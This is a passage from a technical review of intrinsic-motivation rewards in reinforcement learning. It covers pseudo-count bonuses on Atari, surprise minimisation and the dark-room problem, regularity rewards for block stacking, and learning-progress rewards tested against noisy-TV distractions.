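added to the game's reward. An image with a pseudo-count of zero earned 0.5, one with a pseudo-count of 1 earned about 0.05, and one with a pseudo-count of 100 earned 0.005. The researchers read the agent's position from the game's memory to see which rooms it reached, but they did not give the agent this information.

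After 50 million frames, or about 230 hours of play at normal speed, the agent with the bonus had visited 15 rooms and averaged 2,461 points. The agent without it had visited two rooms, and most earlier agents had averaged close to zero points. The average with the bonus rose to 3,439 after 100 million frames, and one of the five runs consistently scored 6,600.

These scores also depended on a change to Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning passes a reward back mainly one step at a time, so a bonus for entering a new room may fade before it affects the decisions that led there. Bellemare and colleagues therefore mixed in the Monte Carlo return, the sum of rewards the agent actually received during the rest of the game. Without this change, the agent with the bonus still explored more than the agent without it, but its performance soon deteriorated.

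The definition of an episode also mattered. An agent trained with the same kind of bonus and A3C, an algorithm that trains the policy directly, averaged 142.5 points on Montezuma's Revenge when each lost life ended an episode. It averaged 1,127 when an episode lasted until the end of the game. Differences of this size make it hard to judge a bonus by comparing scores from separate papers.

### PixelCNN in place of the simple model

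In *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested whether a better density model would produce a better bonus. They used PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. They kept the 42 by 42 images but made the network much smaller, because every step of play required two evaluations and one training update. Their version had two main processing blocks with 16 channels each, compared with 15 blocks and 128 channels in the original.

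PixelCNN gave higher maximum scores than CTS in 52 of 57 games. The table shows six of the seven games that Ostrovski and colleagues classed as hard to explore and having sparse rewards. The scores with a bonus are maximums over 150 million frames, averaged over three runs. The scores without a bonus come from an earlier paper on DQN.

| Game | DQN without bonus | With CTS | With PixelCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
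| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 3,705.5 | 2,514.3 |
| Private Eye | 146.7 | 8,358.7 | 15,806.5 |
| Venture | 163 | 82.2 | 1,356.3 |
| Gravitar | 473 | 498.3 | 859.1 |
| Solaris | 3,482.8 | 2,863.6 | 5,501.5 |
| Pitfall! | −286.1 | 0 | 0 |

The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent scored lower with PixelCNN than with the simple model. Some runs with a much larger bonus reached 6,600 points, but the larger bonus could make training less stable and reduce long-term performance. With only three runs per setting, the difference in this game is weak evidence about which model is better.

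Ostrovski and colleagues attribute PixelCNN's general advantage to smoother gains. PixelCNN's gains were usually small, with clear peaks at rare events, while CTS produced larger gains that varied more from frame to frame. In games where exploration is easy, small gains distort the task reward less.

In the hardest games with sparse rewards, neither the Monte Carlo return nor the PixelCNN bonus helped much alone, but using both led to rapid progress.

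Later comparisons suggest that the old bonuses were limited partly by the agents that used them. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) combined several bonuses with Rainbow, a stronger relative of DQN. With Rainbow, the CTS bonus reached 5,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge within 200 million frames. This matched newer methods, including random network distillation (RND), which rewards an agent for errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network. However, the benchmark used only RND's basic bonus, without techniques that had been critical to RND's original results. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also found that PixelCNN, RND and its own way of estimating counts performed similarly.

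*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) notes, however, that density-model bonuses based on pseudo-counts or prediction gain are difficult to use with many games running in parallel, a common way to collect more experience.

Scores have since risen well beyond these. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, list 8,152 points for the full RND method and about 14,517 for the best intrinsic reward in their comparison. Their own method searches from saved game states instead of training on an intrinsic reward, and it led to policies that averaged 196,312 points. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that a reward for falling prediction error also produced exploration in the game.

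### The learning rate changes the count

A density model can predict images accurately and still give misleading pseudo-counts, because the rise from ρ to ρ′ depends on how strongly the model reacts to a single image. Suppose a model moves an image's probability a fixed fraction α of the way towards 1 each time the image appears. Substituting this into the formula for the pseudo-count gives

N = ρ(1 − α) / α.

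If α is 0.01 and the image makes up a tenth of all frames, N stays at about 9.9 however long the agent plays. After a million frames, the true count is about 100,000 and the bonus, 1/√N, should have fallen to 0.003, but the model still gives 0.32. For the pseudo-count to grow in proportion to the true count, the learning rate has to fall in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of frames so far.

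PixelCNN did not learn well with such a schedule. Ostrovski and colleagues got one of the lowest prediction losses with a constant learning rate of 0.001, so they kept that rate and multiplied the prediction gain by 0.1/√n instead. After a million frames, this factor is 0.0001. A gain of 10 nats then counts as 0.001, which gives a pseudo-count of about 1,000 and a bonus of 0.03. They chose the factor because it worked well in experiments, so the pseudo-count depended on their choice as well as on the agent's experience.

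A neural network can also become worse at predicting an image right after training on it, if the update is too large. The gain is then negative, and the pseudo-count formula no longer gives a valid count. Ostrovski and colleagues set negative gains to zero, which makes the pseudo-count infinite and the bonus zero. The theorem does not cover this case because it requires learning-positive models.

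One benefit of the constant learning rate was that moving to another room continued to produce some gain, because PixelCNN kept adapting to recent frames. These small rewards acted as milestones that the agent learned to return to. But Ostrovski and colleagues report that the agent also kept going back to one side of a room that contained a torch, where it earned no points.

### Large changes on the screen

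An image's log probability is the sum of its pixels' log probabilities, so every pixel contributes to the prediction gain regardless of its importance in the game. Suppose a flash changes the whole screen, and training on that frame raises the log probability of each of its 1,764 pixels by 0.01 nats, for a total gain of 17.6 nats. If a new key covers six pixels and each gains 0.5 nats, the total is 3 nats. Ostrovski and colleagues saw a related effect in Pong, where the model's loss jumped whenever an episode began with a distinctive green frame.

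Static is a more persistent problem. Suppose a model keeps a separate tally of the eight grey shades for each pixel. After n frames of static, training on one more frame gains about 7/n nats per pixel, or 12,348/n for the whole image. After a million frames, the pseudo-count is about 80. A blank wall that filled the screen for the same time would have a pseudo-count of about a million, so the static would still earn a bonus roughly 110 times as large. Unlike a reward for prediction error, this bonus fades, but so slowly that static could keep an agent watching for much of its training.

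Some changes, such as a countdown timer or passing traffic, follow regular patterns but have nothing to do with the agent (Lintunen and Machado, 2026, *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*). Lintunen and Machado train a network to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it, which favors a code that keeps what the agent can influence. Their agent learns skills that raise or lower slowly changing features of this code, much as the iCub learned to change its slow features. Across ten difficult Atari games, the agent did better when it learned the slow features with this training than without it. A density model of whole screens has no comparable way to separate the agent's effects from other changes.

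### Novel images and useful ones

In many Atari games, a player has to make progress to see anything new. This helps explain why the agents that Ostrovski and colleagues trained on the PixelCNN bonus alone still got high game scores. In other games, looking for novelty competes with scoring. Bellemare and colleagues found that adding the CTS bonus to A3C raised its average score in Zaxxon from 121 to 7,956, but lowered it in H.E.R.O. from 32,613 to 15,077. Across all the games, A3C without the bonus had the best score in 26 and A3C with it in 24.

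More training does not always fix this conflict. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) constructs a small environment with four possible observations, where the agent can begin with a useful inspection. After an inspection, it receives at most two observations other than zero, however it acts. The paper proves that with at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the total pseudo-count bonus skips the inspection.

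The bonus rewards variety because the nth appearance of an observation earns 1/√n. If 64 observations are divided equally among four types, they earn about 26.7 in total. If 62 are identical and the other two are each unique, the total is only about 16.4. An agent that maximises this bonus therefore gives up useful information to get a more varied series of observations.

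## Rewarding observations that are already easy to compress

The Atari agents received a bonus for screens unlike those their density model had already learned. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) instead rewarded agents for observations to which a density model gives a high probability. This rewards compression quality, not the improvement in compression that Schmidhuber called for. Berseth and colleagues argue that the agent won't just stare at a blank wall, as one might expect, if its world keeps disturbing it.

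### A density model that starts afresh

The name SMiRL stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, where surprise is another word for code length. The reward at time t is

r(sₜ) = log p(sₜ | θₜ₋₁),

where sₜ is the new observation and θₜ₋₁ holds the parameters of a density model fitted to the earlier observations of the same episode. The system then adds sₜ to the record and refits the model. It empties the record when a new episode begins, so an observation counts as familiar only if the agent has seen something like it since then.

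In the team's version of Tetris, the board has 4 by 10 cells, and the model stores the fraction of frames in which each cell held a block. Suppose every fraction is 0.1. An empty cell then adds ln 0.9, or about −0.11, to the reward, and a filled cell adds ln 0.1, or about −2.3. The total reward is about −4 for an empty board and about −48 for a board with 20 filled cells.

The same board can earn different rewards at different times, depending on what the agent has seen before. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action. Berseth and colleagues therefore give the policy the model's parameters and the time step along with the observation. The policy can then also account for how the model will change. For example, an unfamiliar place lowers the reward at first, but it becomes familiar if the agent stays there.

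For images, the simplest version fits a bell curve to each pixel of a shrunken greyscale image. Another version uses a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. The autoencoder needs more data than one episode provides, so it keeps training across episodes. Within each episode, the system fits a bell curve to each number in the code and rewards the agent for likely codes. The reward therefore doesn't depend on any detail that the encoder drops. It also changes as the encoder learns, although this did not hurt results in the experiments.

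### Tetris, fireballs and a cliff edge

The agents in the main tests received no task reward. In Tetris, the surprise minimiser learned to play almost perfectly and stopped losing games, matching an agent rewarded for survival. In two scenarios from the game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects flew at it. The autoencoder version learned faster in one of the Doom scenarios and in two of the humanoid tasks.

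Berseth and colleagues compared these agents with two that sought novelty, one using random network distillation (RND) and the other a reward for prediction error. In Tetris, the novelty-seeking agents built increasingly varied piles of blocks instead of clearing rows, and their scores fell during training. When they controlled a humanoid, they made it jump off the cliff.

An agent that minimises surprise may still need help with exploration. In a maze called HauntedHouse, enemies chase the agent, and a safe room lies behind doors whose positions change in every episode. Searching for the doors raises surprise at first, but the safe room then keeps it low. The agent did not explore enough to reach the room until it also received a count-based bonus for visiting new places. The two rewards can work together because the bonus measures novelty over all of training, while the surprise reward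 measures it within one episode.

The reward also worked when added to a task reward. In a walking task, it sped up learning and reduced falls. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added it, with a weight of about 0.12, to the reward of a simulated system for managing energy demand, and energy use became steadier.

But the agents' apparent tendency to stay alive came partly from how the researchers set up the games. In Doom, the agent at first learned to die as soon as possible, which returned it to a familiar starting position, so the researchers had to make the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, the agent tended to end the game quickly by piling the pieces into one tower, so they let the episode continue after a loss, with a cleared board but the same density model. Every loss then led to more frames, and the agent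 had to keep the board orderly for the full episode. When they also fixed the episode length for the humanoid, it still learned to avoid falls on the cliff and the pedestal, but had difficulty on a moving treadmill.

### When order takes work

Berseth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a robot that builds a shelter against changing weather. Suppose the weather outside takes 3 bits per time step to encode. The robot needs 10 steps to build the shelter, and each takes 6 bits to encode because the half-built walls look unfamiliar. After that, the view inside takes almost no bits. Over 100 steps, a robot that stays outside accumulates 300 bits of surprise, and one that builds the shelter accumulates about 60. If the weather never changed, a robot that stood still would accumulate almost no surprise, and building the shelter would only add 60 bits.

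The team proposed a way to tell such worlds apart using the entropy of the agent's observations, which is their average code length under the best possible code. They measured how much RND and the surprise minimiser each changed this entropy compared with random actions, and added the two changes. A negative sum indicates an unstable world, where disorder arises by itself and skill can reduce it.

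| Game | Change with RND | Change with surprise minimiser | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | +1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Doom, TakeCover | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Assault (Atari) | +11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| River Raid (Atari) | −5.5 | +5.8 | +0.3 |
| Gravitar (Atari) | +30.8 | −26.5 | +4.3 |
| Berzerk (Atari) | +17.2 | −2.9 | +14.3 |

The measure depends on the algorithms as well as the game. In River Raid, the surprise minimiser had more varied observations than random play, so it failed at its objective. The researchers chose their main test environments for their instability and expected the method to do poorly on most Atari games. Their results therefore show what the reward can do under favourable conditions.

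### The dark-room problem

*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) tested the reward in two grid worlds. In one, butterflies moved around at random, and the surprise minimiser learned to catch them because fewer butterflies made the scene more predictable. In the other, a maze where nothing moved by itself, the agent stood still. An agent rewarded for high surprise explored the maze and found the exit, but it avoided the butterflies to keep them moving.

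The failure in the maze is an example of the dark-room problem, in which an agent that minimises surprise finds a place where nothing happens and stays there. This can happen even when other things in the scene are moving. On images from the Atari game Freeway, the surprise minimiser scored zero, probably because the chicken it controls cannot stop the traffic, so the chicken is the only part of the picture the agent can make more predictable.

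The problem first arose as an objection to the free-energy principle, a neuroscience theory that organisms act to keep their surprise low. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that such an organism should stay in a dark room forever, and that this is a biological dead end.

The usual reply is that surprise depends on the organism's model of the world. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes H[S], the entropy of an agent's states, from H[S|m], the long-term surprise of those states given a model m that includes the agent's prior beliefs. These beliefs may be evolved, such as an aversion to dehydration, or learned. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* gives the example that a human does not expect to spend long periods in the dark, although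 a bat might.

Suppose an agent's model gives total darkness a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the view of a lit room a probability of 1 in 16. A dark frame then takes about 10 bits to encode and a lit frame takes 4, so the agent should leave the dark room even though nothing in it changes. But if the model keeps learning from what the agent sees, it gives darkness a higher probability after every dark frame, and a dark frame soon takes fewer bits than a lit one. This argument therefore works only if some of the model's prior beliefs resist change from experience.

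Another reply is that agents leave the dark room because they optimistically expect to find information and useful things outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that optimism alone does not explain why an agent would leave, because by the same reasoning an agent that prefers the dark would be "optimistic" about sitting there.

None of these replies solves the problem for an agent whose density model starts each episode empty. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) point out in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* that the standard answer relies on prior beliefs, which a reward without preferences lacks. Berseth and colleagues tried something close to such beliefs in the walking task. They filled the density model's record in advance with eight 256-step recordings of walking, and the humanoid learned faster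 and fell less. Standing still would be surprising under such a model, at least until the agent had stood still long enough to outweigh the 2,048 recorded steps. But the designer then has to supply examples of the desired behaviour, which the agent partly imitates.

### Choosing between more and less surprise

Other researchers have kept the reward for low surprise but added a reason to leave the dark room. In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021), one policy seeks surprise and another minimises it. The paper defines a dark room as a state whose observations have the lowest possible entropy. If such rooms are spread throughout the world and the minimiser can always reach one, the surprise seeker does best by leading it to as many different ones as possible, so the agent as a whole explores. Hugessen and colleagues warn, however, that training two opponents in this way can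 be unstable.

Hugessen and colleagues used a single agent that either maximises or minimises surprise for a whole episode. A simple learning algorithm chooses the direction at the start of each episode and afterwards receives the score

f = |H − H_rand| / H_rand,

where H is the entropy of the episode's observations and H_rand is the entropy under random actions. If random actions give 100 bits, minimising gives 60 and maximising gives 110, the scores are 0.4 and 0.1, and the algorithm learns to minimise.

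This agent found the exit of the maze and caught more than half of the butterflies on a large map. In the image version of Freeway, it did slightly better than the agent that always maximised surprise. But the score measures control over entropy, whether or not that control is useful. On a map crowded with butterflies, where even random movement catches many of them, the agent learned to avoid them because that changed the entropy most.

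Furutanpey and Dustdar propose a single reward that needs no such choice. Their target is information gain minus a penalty for unpredictable outcomes:

U = I − λE[H].

I is the information the agent is expected to gain about how the world works, and E[H] is the randomness that would remain even with perfect knowledge of it. The first term sends the agent to places it has not yet learned about. Once it has learned about them, only the penalty on E[H] remains, which favors predictable outcomes. In practice, the system estimates the first term from visit counts.

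They compared this reward with five alternatives on small versions of the two grid worlds, with 15 runs each. One alternative was the task reward itself, used as a reference.

| Method | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 2.29 | 0 |
| Surprise minimiser | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| Disagreement between world models | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| RND | 3.26 | 1.00 |
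| Task reward | 4.11 | 0.93 |
| Information gain minus penalty | 3.47 | 0.79 |

The surprise minimiser barely beat random movement with the butterflies and failed in the maze, as expected. But RND did well in both worlds, so the results do not show that an agent needs a reward for predictability. The new method's visit counts also distinguished states by how many butterflies were left, so each catch counted as novel. Furutanpey and Dustdar acknowledge that this was the main incentive for catching them. By the end of training in the maze, the agent had little left to learn, and its success rate was 0.04. The method has not yet been tried on images, where it would need something like a density model in place of the counts.

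### Blocks in a row and blocks in a stack

An agent can also be rewarded for an orderly scene, whether or not it has seen the scene before. Sancaktar, Piater and Martius (2023), in *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play*, took this approach with a simulated robot arm and a set of blocks, inspired by how children build symmetrical structures. Their reward, RaIR, uses the positions of the objects rather than pixels.

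The system first describes the scene as a collection of symbols. In the main version, each pair of blocks contributes one symbol, the horizontal distance between them along the x and y axes, rounded and without its sign. If p(x) is the share of pairs with symbol x, the reward is the negative entropy of these shares:

r = Σ p(x) log p(x).

Repeated distances raise the reward because a repetitive description has a shorter code. Four blocks, for example, form six pairs. If the blocks stand in an evenly spaced row, three pairs are one space apart, two are two spaces apart and one is three spaces apart. These shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 give an entropy of 1.46 bits. If all six distances differ, the entropy is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits.

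| Arrangement of four blocks | Times each distance occurs | Reward (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | −2.58 |
| Square | 2, 2, 2 | −1.58 |
| Evenly spaced row | 3, 2, 1 | −1.46 |
| Two stacks of two | 4, 2 | −0.92 |
| One stack | 6 | 0 |

The single stack earns the most reward because the symbols ignore height and so give all its blocks the same position. The researchers left height out deliberately, because when they included it, a stack and a row of the same length earned the same reward, and the robot built only patterns on the ground. The designer's choice of symbols therefore determines much of what the robot builds.

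The robot planned each action by using a model to predict the results of many possible action sequences. It carried out the first action of the best sequence and then planned again. With a perfect simulator as its model, it built stacks of all six blocks. It could also copy structures outside its reach, because repeating an existing pattern makes the distances within that pattern occur more often. It copied a three-block pyramid in 11 of 15 attempts.

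### A finished pattern is another dark room

In the main experiment, the robot had to learn its own model during 600,000 steps of play without a task. Sancaktar and colleagues combined regularity with a reward for uncertainty. They trained five world models and measured how much their predictions disagreed, which shows where the robot still has something to learn. The full reward was

r = r_regularity + 0.1 · r_disagreement.

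A robot rewarded for regularity alone tended to arrange the blocks in a spaced row and then leave them untouched for the rest of the episode. Moving any block would break the pattern, and the robot could not find a better one within its planning horizon. Early on, mistakes in its models partly hid this problem, because the robot gained new experience from failed attempts to make patterns that the models had wrongly predicted. As the models improved, the robot moved the blocks less. The disagreement reward encouraged it to take finished patterns apart.

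After free play, the researchers gave the robot new tasks, which it had to solve by planning with the models it had learned. The table shows the average success rates over five runs.

| Task | Regularity and disagreement | Regularity only | Disagreement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of 3 | 75% | 64% | 40% |
| Two towers of 2 | 77% | 62% | 52% |
| Pyramid of 5 | 49% | 25% | 14% |
| Pyramid of 6 | 18% | 10% | 2% |
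| Moving blocks to given places | 90% | 74% | 90% |
| Throwing | 32% | 21% | 49% |

Combining the regularity reward with disagreement worked best for building, but worse than disagreement alone for throwing. Disagreement rewards chaotic events, such as tumbling blocks, because small errors in predicting them grow quickly. Adding the regularity reward shifted the robot's practice from chaotic events towards orderly ones, and it helped most when the later tasks were orderly.

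Sancaktar and colleagues also tried rewarding short output from the file compressor bzip2. This produced regular patterns too, but bzip2 handles very short inputs poorly, and some coordinates compressed better than others only because of how the computer stored them. A robot with a camera would first have to divide each image into objects and decide which of their properties to compare, whereas the simulator supplied the position of every block.

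### Interest without a learning compressor

A compressor like bzip2 never improves, so it cannot make progress on old data by learning. Schaul, Pape and colleagues (2011), in *Coherence Progress*, looked for a measure of interest that works with such a fixed compressor. They start from the amount of space saved by compressing two sets of data together:

s(a, b) = l(a) + l(b) − l(a ∪ b),

where l is the compressed length. The coherence of a history is the average of this saving over different ways of dividing the history into two parts. Coherence progress is the increase in coherence when a new observation arrives.

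A blank image adds almost nothing to any compressed length, so its coherence progress is close to zero. Static has a long code but does not help to compress anything else, so it also scores close to zero. The reward for repetition falls quickly. If every observation is the same patternless string of 1,000 bits, the reward is 500 bits for the second copy, 250 for the third and 125 for the fourth. The measure therefore gives an agent little reward for watching a blank wall or a noisy TV, even though its compressor does not learn.

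Schaul and colleagues tested coherence progress on Wikipedia articles about animals. Starting from "Human", a program that always added the article with the highest score to its history chose "Chimpanzee", "Hippopotamus", "Jaguar" and "Leopard". It never chose an empty article, a scrambled one or a repeat. In another test, when the history contained only articles about films, other film articles scored higher than articles about animals. An agent that used the measure might therefore keep to subjects it already knew.

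The measure is also hard to compute, because the number of ways to divide a history doubles with each observation. The researchers therefore used 200 random divisions, but the estimates became noisier as the history grew. They did not train an agent with the measure.

### Compressible actions

*Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (Saanum, Éltető and colleagues, 2023) applied compression to an agent's actions instead of its observations. Walking and running repeat the same movements, so the actions that produce them should compress well. One agent, LZ-SAC, compresses its recent actions with the file compressor LZ4, then adds the next action and compresses them again. Its reward is the task reward minus a penalty proportional to the increase in compressed length. Another agent, SPAC, trains a neural network to predict its next action from earlier ones and receives a bonus for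 predictable actions.

The task reward is essential, because an agent rewarded only for compressible actions could repeat one action forever. Saanum and colleagues tested both agents on eight simulated control tasks. LZ-SAC learned faster than SAC, the standard algorithm it was based on, in most tasks and matched it in the rest. SPAC found simpler movements, and sometimes held a joint at a constant setting throughout. But in the running, hopping and walking tasks it earned only about 75% as much reward as LZ-SAC. Saanum and colleagues attribute the lower reward to the time SPAC's network needs to learn a movement before it can recognise it as simple.

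LZ-SAC also earned the most reward at every level of noise in its observations, largely because it already earned more without noise. Noise reduced its average reward to 28% of the noise-free level, and SAC's to 30%.

A sufficiently powerful network could learn to predict even complicated movements, and SPAC's bonus would then no longer favour simple ones. Saanum and colleagues suggest also penalising the agent for the length of the description of the network itself, which the two-part code also counts.

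## Rewarding falling prediction error in noisy visual worlds

An agent that seeks predictable images may settle in a dark room, while one that seeks prediction errors may settle in front of static. To avoid both problems, Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 to reward the fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. Researchers have since tested versions of this idea with deep networks in worlds with deliberately added noise.

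### A television with a remote control

Burda and colleagues saw no sign of the noisy TV problem in their 2018 game experiments, so they built a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms to produce it. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal. With the task reward alone, it never found the goal. With an added reward for prediction error, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

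The team then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still reached the goal consistently after long enough training. The television would have attracted the agent even with a perfect world model. If there were 16 equally likely channels, the model would need 4 bits to encode each new picture but almost none to encode a familiar corridor.

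The slowdown occurred with both codes the team used to compute the error. One came from a random network, and the other from a network trained to infer the agent's actions. That training should filter out whatever the agent cannot influence, but a television with a remote control passes through this filter because a new picture reveals which action the agent took.

Noise can attract an agent without making it much worse at its task. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) added a random number to the observations in one room of a four-room maze. An agent rewarded by random network distillation (RND) spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in that room as a goal-directed agent did, but its success rate fell by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the goal-directed agent. A screen full of static would probably distract an agent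 more than this single number did.

An agent can also meet unpredictable images in a world without any noise. In *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026) describe agents in simple grid mazes that see only a small area in front of them. Whenever an agent turns, it sees things that were not in its previous view, so its prediction error stays high however long it trains. Agents rewarded for prediction error turned more and moved forward less than agents with a reward that filters out such errors. The error reward still helped in mazes of three and four rooms, but with six rooms it was hardly better than no intrinsic reward. A robot that turns its camera in an unfamiliar building has the same difficulty.

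### Comparing a model with its older self

Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, placed an agent at the centre of a virtual room, where it could only turn. Each quarter contained one or two balls, and the agent could watch only one quarter at a time. Some balls stood still, moved back and forth or wandered at random. Others behaved more like animals or people, for example by chasing each other or hiding when the agent looked at them. The agent had to choose where to look so that its world model learned as much as possible.

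One way to measure progress is to keep a copy of the model from a few updates ago and compare its error with that of the current model. But a very recent copy is almost identical to the current model, so the difference is too small to guide the agent. Comparing with an older one means storing every copy in between, and Kim and colleagues found more than three copies impractical. Their reward, γ-progress, needs only one extra copy, whose weights slowly follow those of the current model:

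θ_old ← γθ_old + (1 − γ)θ_new

r = L(θ_old) − L(θ_new).

θ is a model's weights, L is its prediction error, and γ is 0.9995. Both models predict the same observations, as Schmidhuber required, but only recent ones, not the whole record.

Suppose one weight jumps from 0 to 1 because the model has learned something, then stays there. The old copy of that weight reaches 0.5 only after about 1,386 updates. The difference between the models therefore lasts long enough for the controller to respond to it, but the agent also keeps earning reward for a while after it has finished learning. Random motion pushes weights back and forth, so most of its effect averages out.

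Kim and colleagues tested the reward in a mixed room, which held one still, one regular, one random and one lifelike behaviour, and in a noisy room, which held three random behaviours and one lifelike one. They ran each test with eight versions of the lifelike behaviour. The first two columns give the inverse of the model's final error, divided by the same value for an agent that turned at random.

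| Reward | Mixed room | Noisy room | Versions in which the agent fixated on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ-progress | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 |
| Progress since the last update | 2.20 | 2.46 | 0 of 8 |
| RND | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 of 8 |
| Disagreement between models | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 of 8 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 of 8 |

The second row shows that a progress reward can avoid noise but still be weak. With the copy from one update ago, the agent was indifferent to what it watched in seven of the eight versions. The poor result for disagreement is more surprising, because several models should eventually agree on the average of a random motion. In these tests they did not, and the remaining disagreement kept the agent watching.

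The averages for γ-progress are uncertain, with standard errors of 3.57 and 5.29, and the paper's performance plots show error bars from only the best five of ten runs. The agent also received the coordinates of every object in view from a perfect encoder rather than learning from pixels, and the researchers specified for the world model which balls affected one another. The experiment therefore tests the reward separately from learning a code for images.

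### Predicting the previous model's error

Hou, An and Du applied the idea to images in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), trains a second network to predict how large the world model's earlier error was in each situation, instead of keeping an old copy of the model. Schmidhuber's 1991 system also used one network to predict another's errors, but LPM computes the reward differently.

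The dynamics model f takes the current image o and action a and predicts the next image. Its error is the logarithm of the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual pixels:

ε = log MSE.

The error network g estimates the average ε that the previous version of f would have had for the same image and action. The intrinsic reward is

r = g(o, a) − ε_new,

or the predicted old error minus the actual new error. The system works as follows:

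1. The agent acts, and f predicts the next image.
2. The system calculates ε and stores it in a short queue with the image and action. In the maze experiment below, the queue held 100 entries.
3. The agent receives the reward r, or zero if the queue is not yet full.
4. After a fixed number of steps, f trains on the stored transitions. At the same time, g trains on the errors in the queue, which come from f before this update.

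Take a door that always opens when the agent pushes it. Suppose the old model's mean squared error for this transition was 0.04, and g has learned this correctly. After training, the error is 0.01. With natural logarithms, the reward is

r = ln 0.04 − ln 0.01 = −3.22 + 4.61 = 1.39.

If the next update leaves the error at 0.01 and g has caught up, the reward falls to zero.

On a screen of static, the error might be 0.06 for half of the frames and 0.10 for the other half, both before and after training. The average of ln 0.06 and ln 0.10 is −2.56, which g learns to predict. A frame with an error of 0.06 then earns +0.26, and one with an error of 0.10 earns −0.26. The reward from static still fluctuates, but it averages zero, so the agent has no reason to stay.

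The logarithm also connects the reward to code length. Suppose the model describes each pixel value by a bell curve around its prediction, with a variance equal to the mean squared error. When that error falls to a quarter of its earlier value, each pixel value takes one bit less to encode. A colour image of 160 by 120 pixels contains 57,600 values, so the door example would save about 57,600 bits per image, not counting the bits needed to encode the model.

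This correspondence fails when errors are very small. A fall from 0.0004 to 0.0001 also earns 1.39, and so does every further fall by the same factor. A stored image has a limited number of colour levels, so once the errors are much smaller than one level, there are no more bits to save. An agent could still keep earning reward from a blank wall as its network slightly improved an almost perfect prediction.

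LPM also departs from Schmidhuber's rule that the old and new models should be tested on the same data so that the contribution of static cancels out. It compares the new model's error on one frame with an average error over earlier frames, so its reward for static fluctuates. Hou, An and Du considered saving the old model and running it on the current transition, but rejected this on theoretical grounds.

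### Tests on digits, a maze and games

The first test used the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. An image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, and an image of a 1 by a random image of a digit from 2 to 9. LPM's reward for both transitions reached zero after about 150 training steps. A rival method, from *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* by Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, needed about 400 steps and temporarily gave the random transition a higher reward. It subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error, so it has to learn how noisy each transition is before it can stop rewarding the noise.

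The random digits earned some reward at first because the prediction error fell until the network learned the best prediction, which is the average of the possible digits. Noise can therefore yield only a limited amount of reward, and a later paper offers a proof of this under its own definition of progress. But the test does not show that LPM gives more reward for learnable transitions than for random ones, since the rewards were similar from the start. The learnable transition was also unusually easy, as the dynamics network only had to copy its input.

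The second test more closely resembled a robot with a camera. An agent without a task reward explored a three-dimensional maze of three rooms, each with different wall textures. It received colour images of 160 by 120 pixels and could visit 2,176 states. The researchers ran ten random seeds in each of three conditions. The first had no noise. In the second, a wall in the middle room showed new random pixels at every step. In the third, whenever the agent chose to do nothing, it saw a random photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset instead of the maze.

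Over the three conditions, LPM visited an average of 1,347.6 states, about 62% of the maze and 95.3 states (7.6%) more than the next-best method. According to the paper's text, LPM had the highest coverage in every condition, but in a figure caption, Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance (EDT) is listed as the best in the maze without noise. EDT rewards an agent for reaching states far from those it has already visited in the same episode.

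| Condition | Best method in the caption | States visited by the best method | States visited by LPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | EDT | 1,276.1 | About 1,268.8 |
| Noisy wall | LPM | 1,434.0 | 1,434.0 |
| Random photographs | LPM | 1,340.0 | 1,340.0 |

The figure of 1,268.8 follows from LPM's overall average and its results in the other two conditions. It supports the caption, although the difference of about seven states is too small to matter. LPM also covered about 165 more states with the noisy wall than without it, which is more important. Noise should not help an agent explore, so the increase may reflect variation between runs. If so, ten runs may be too few to establish an overall lead of 95 states.

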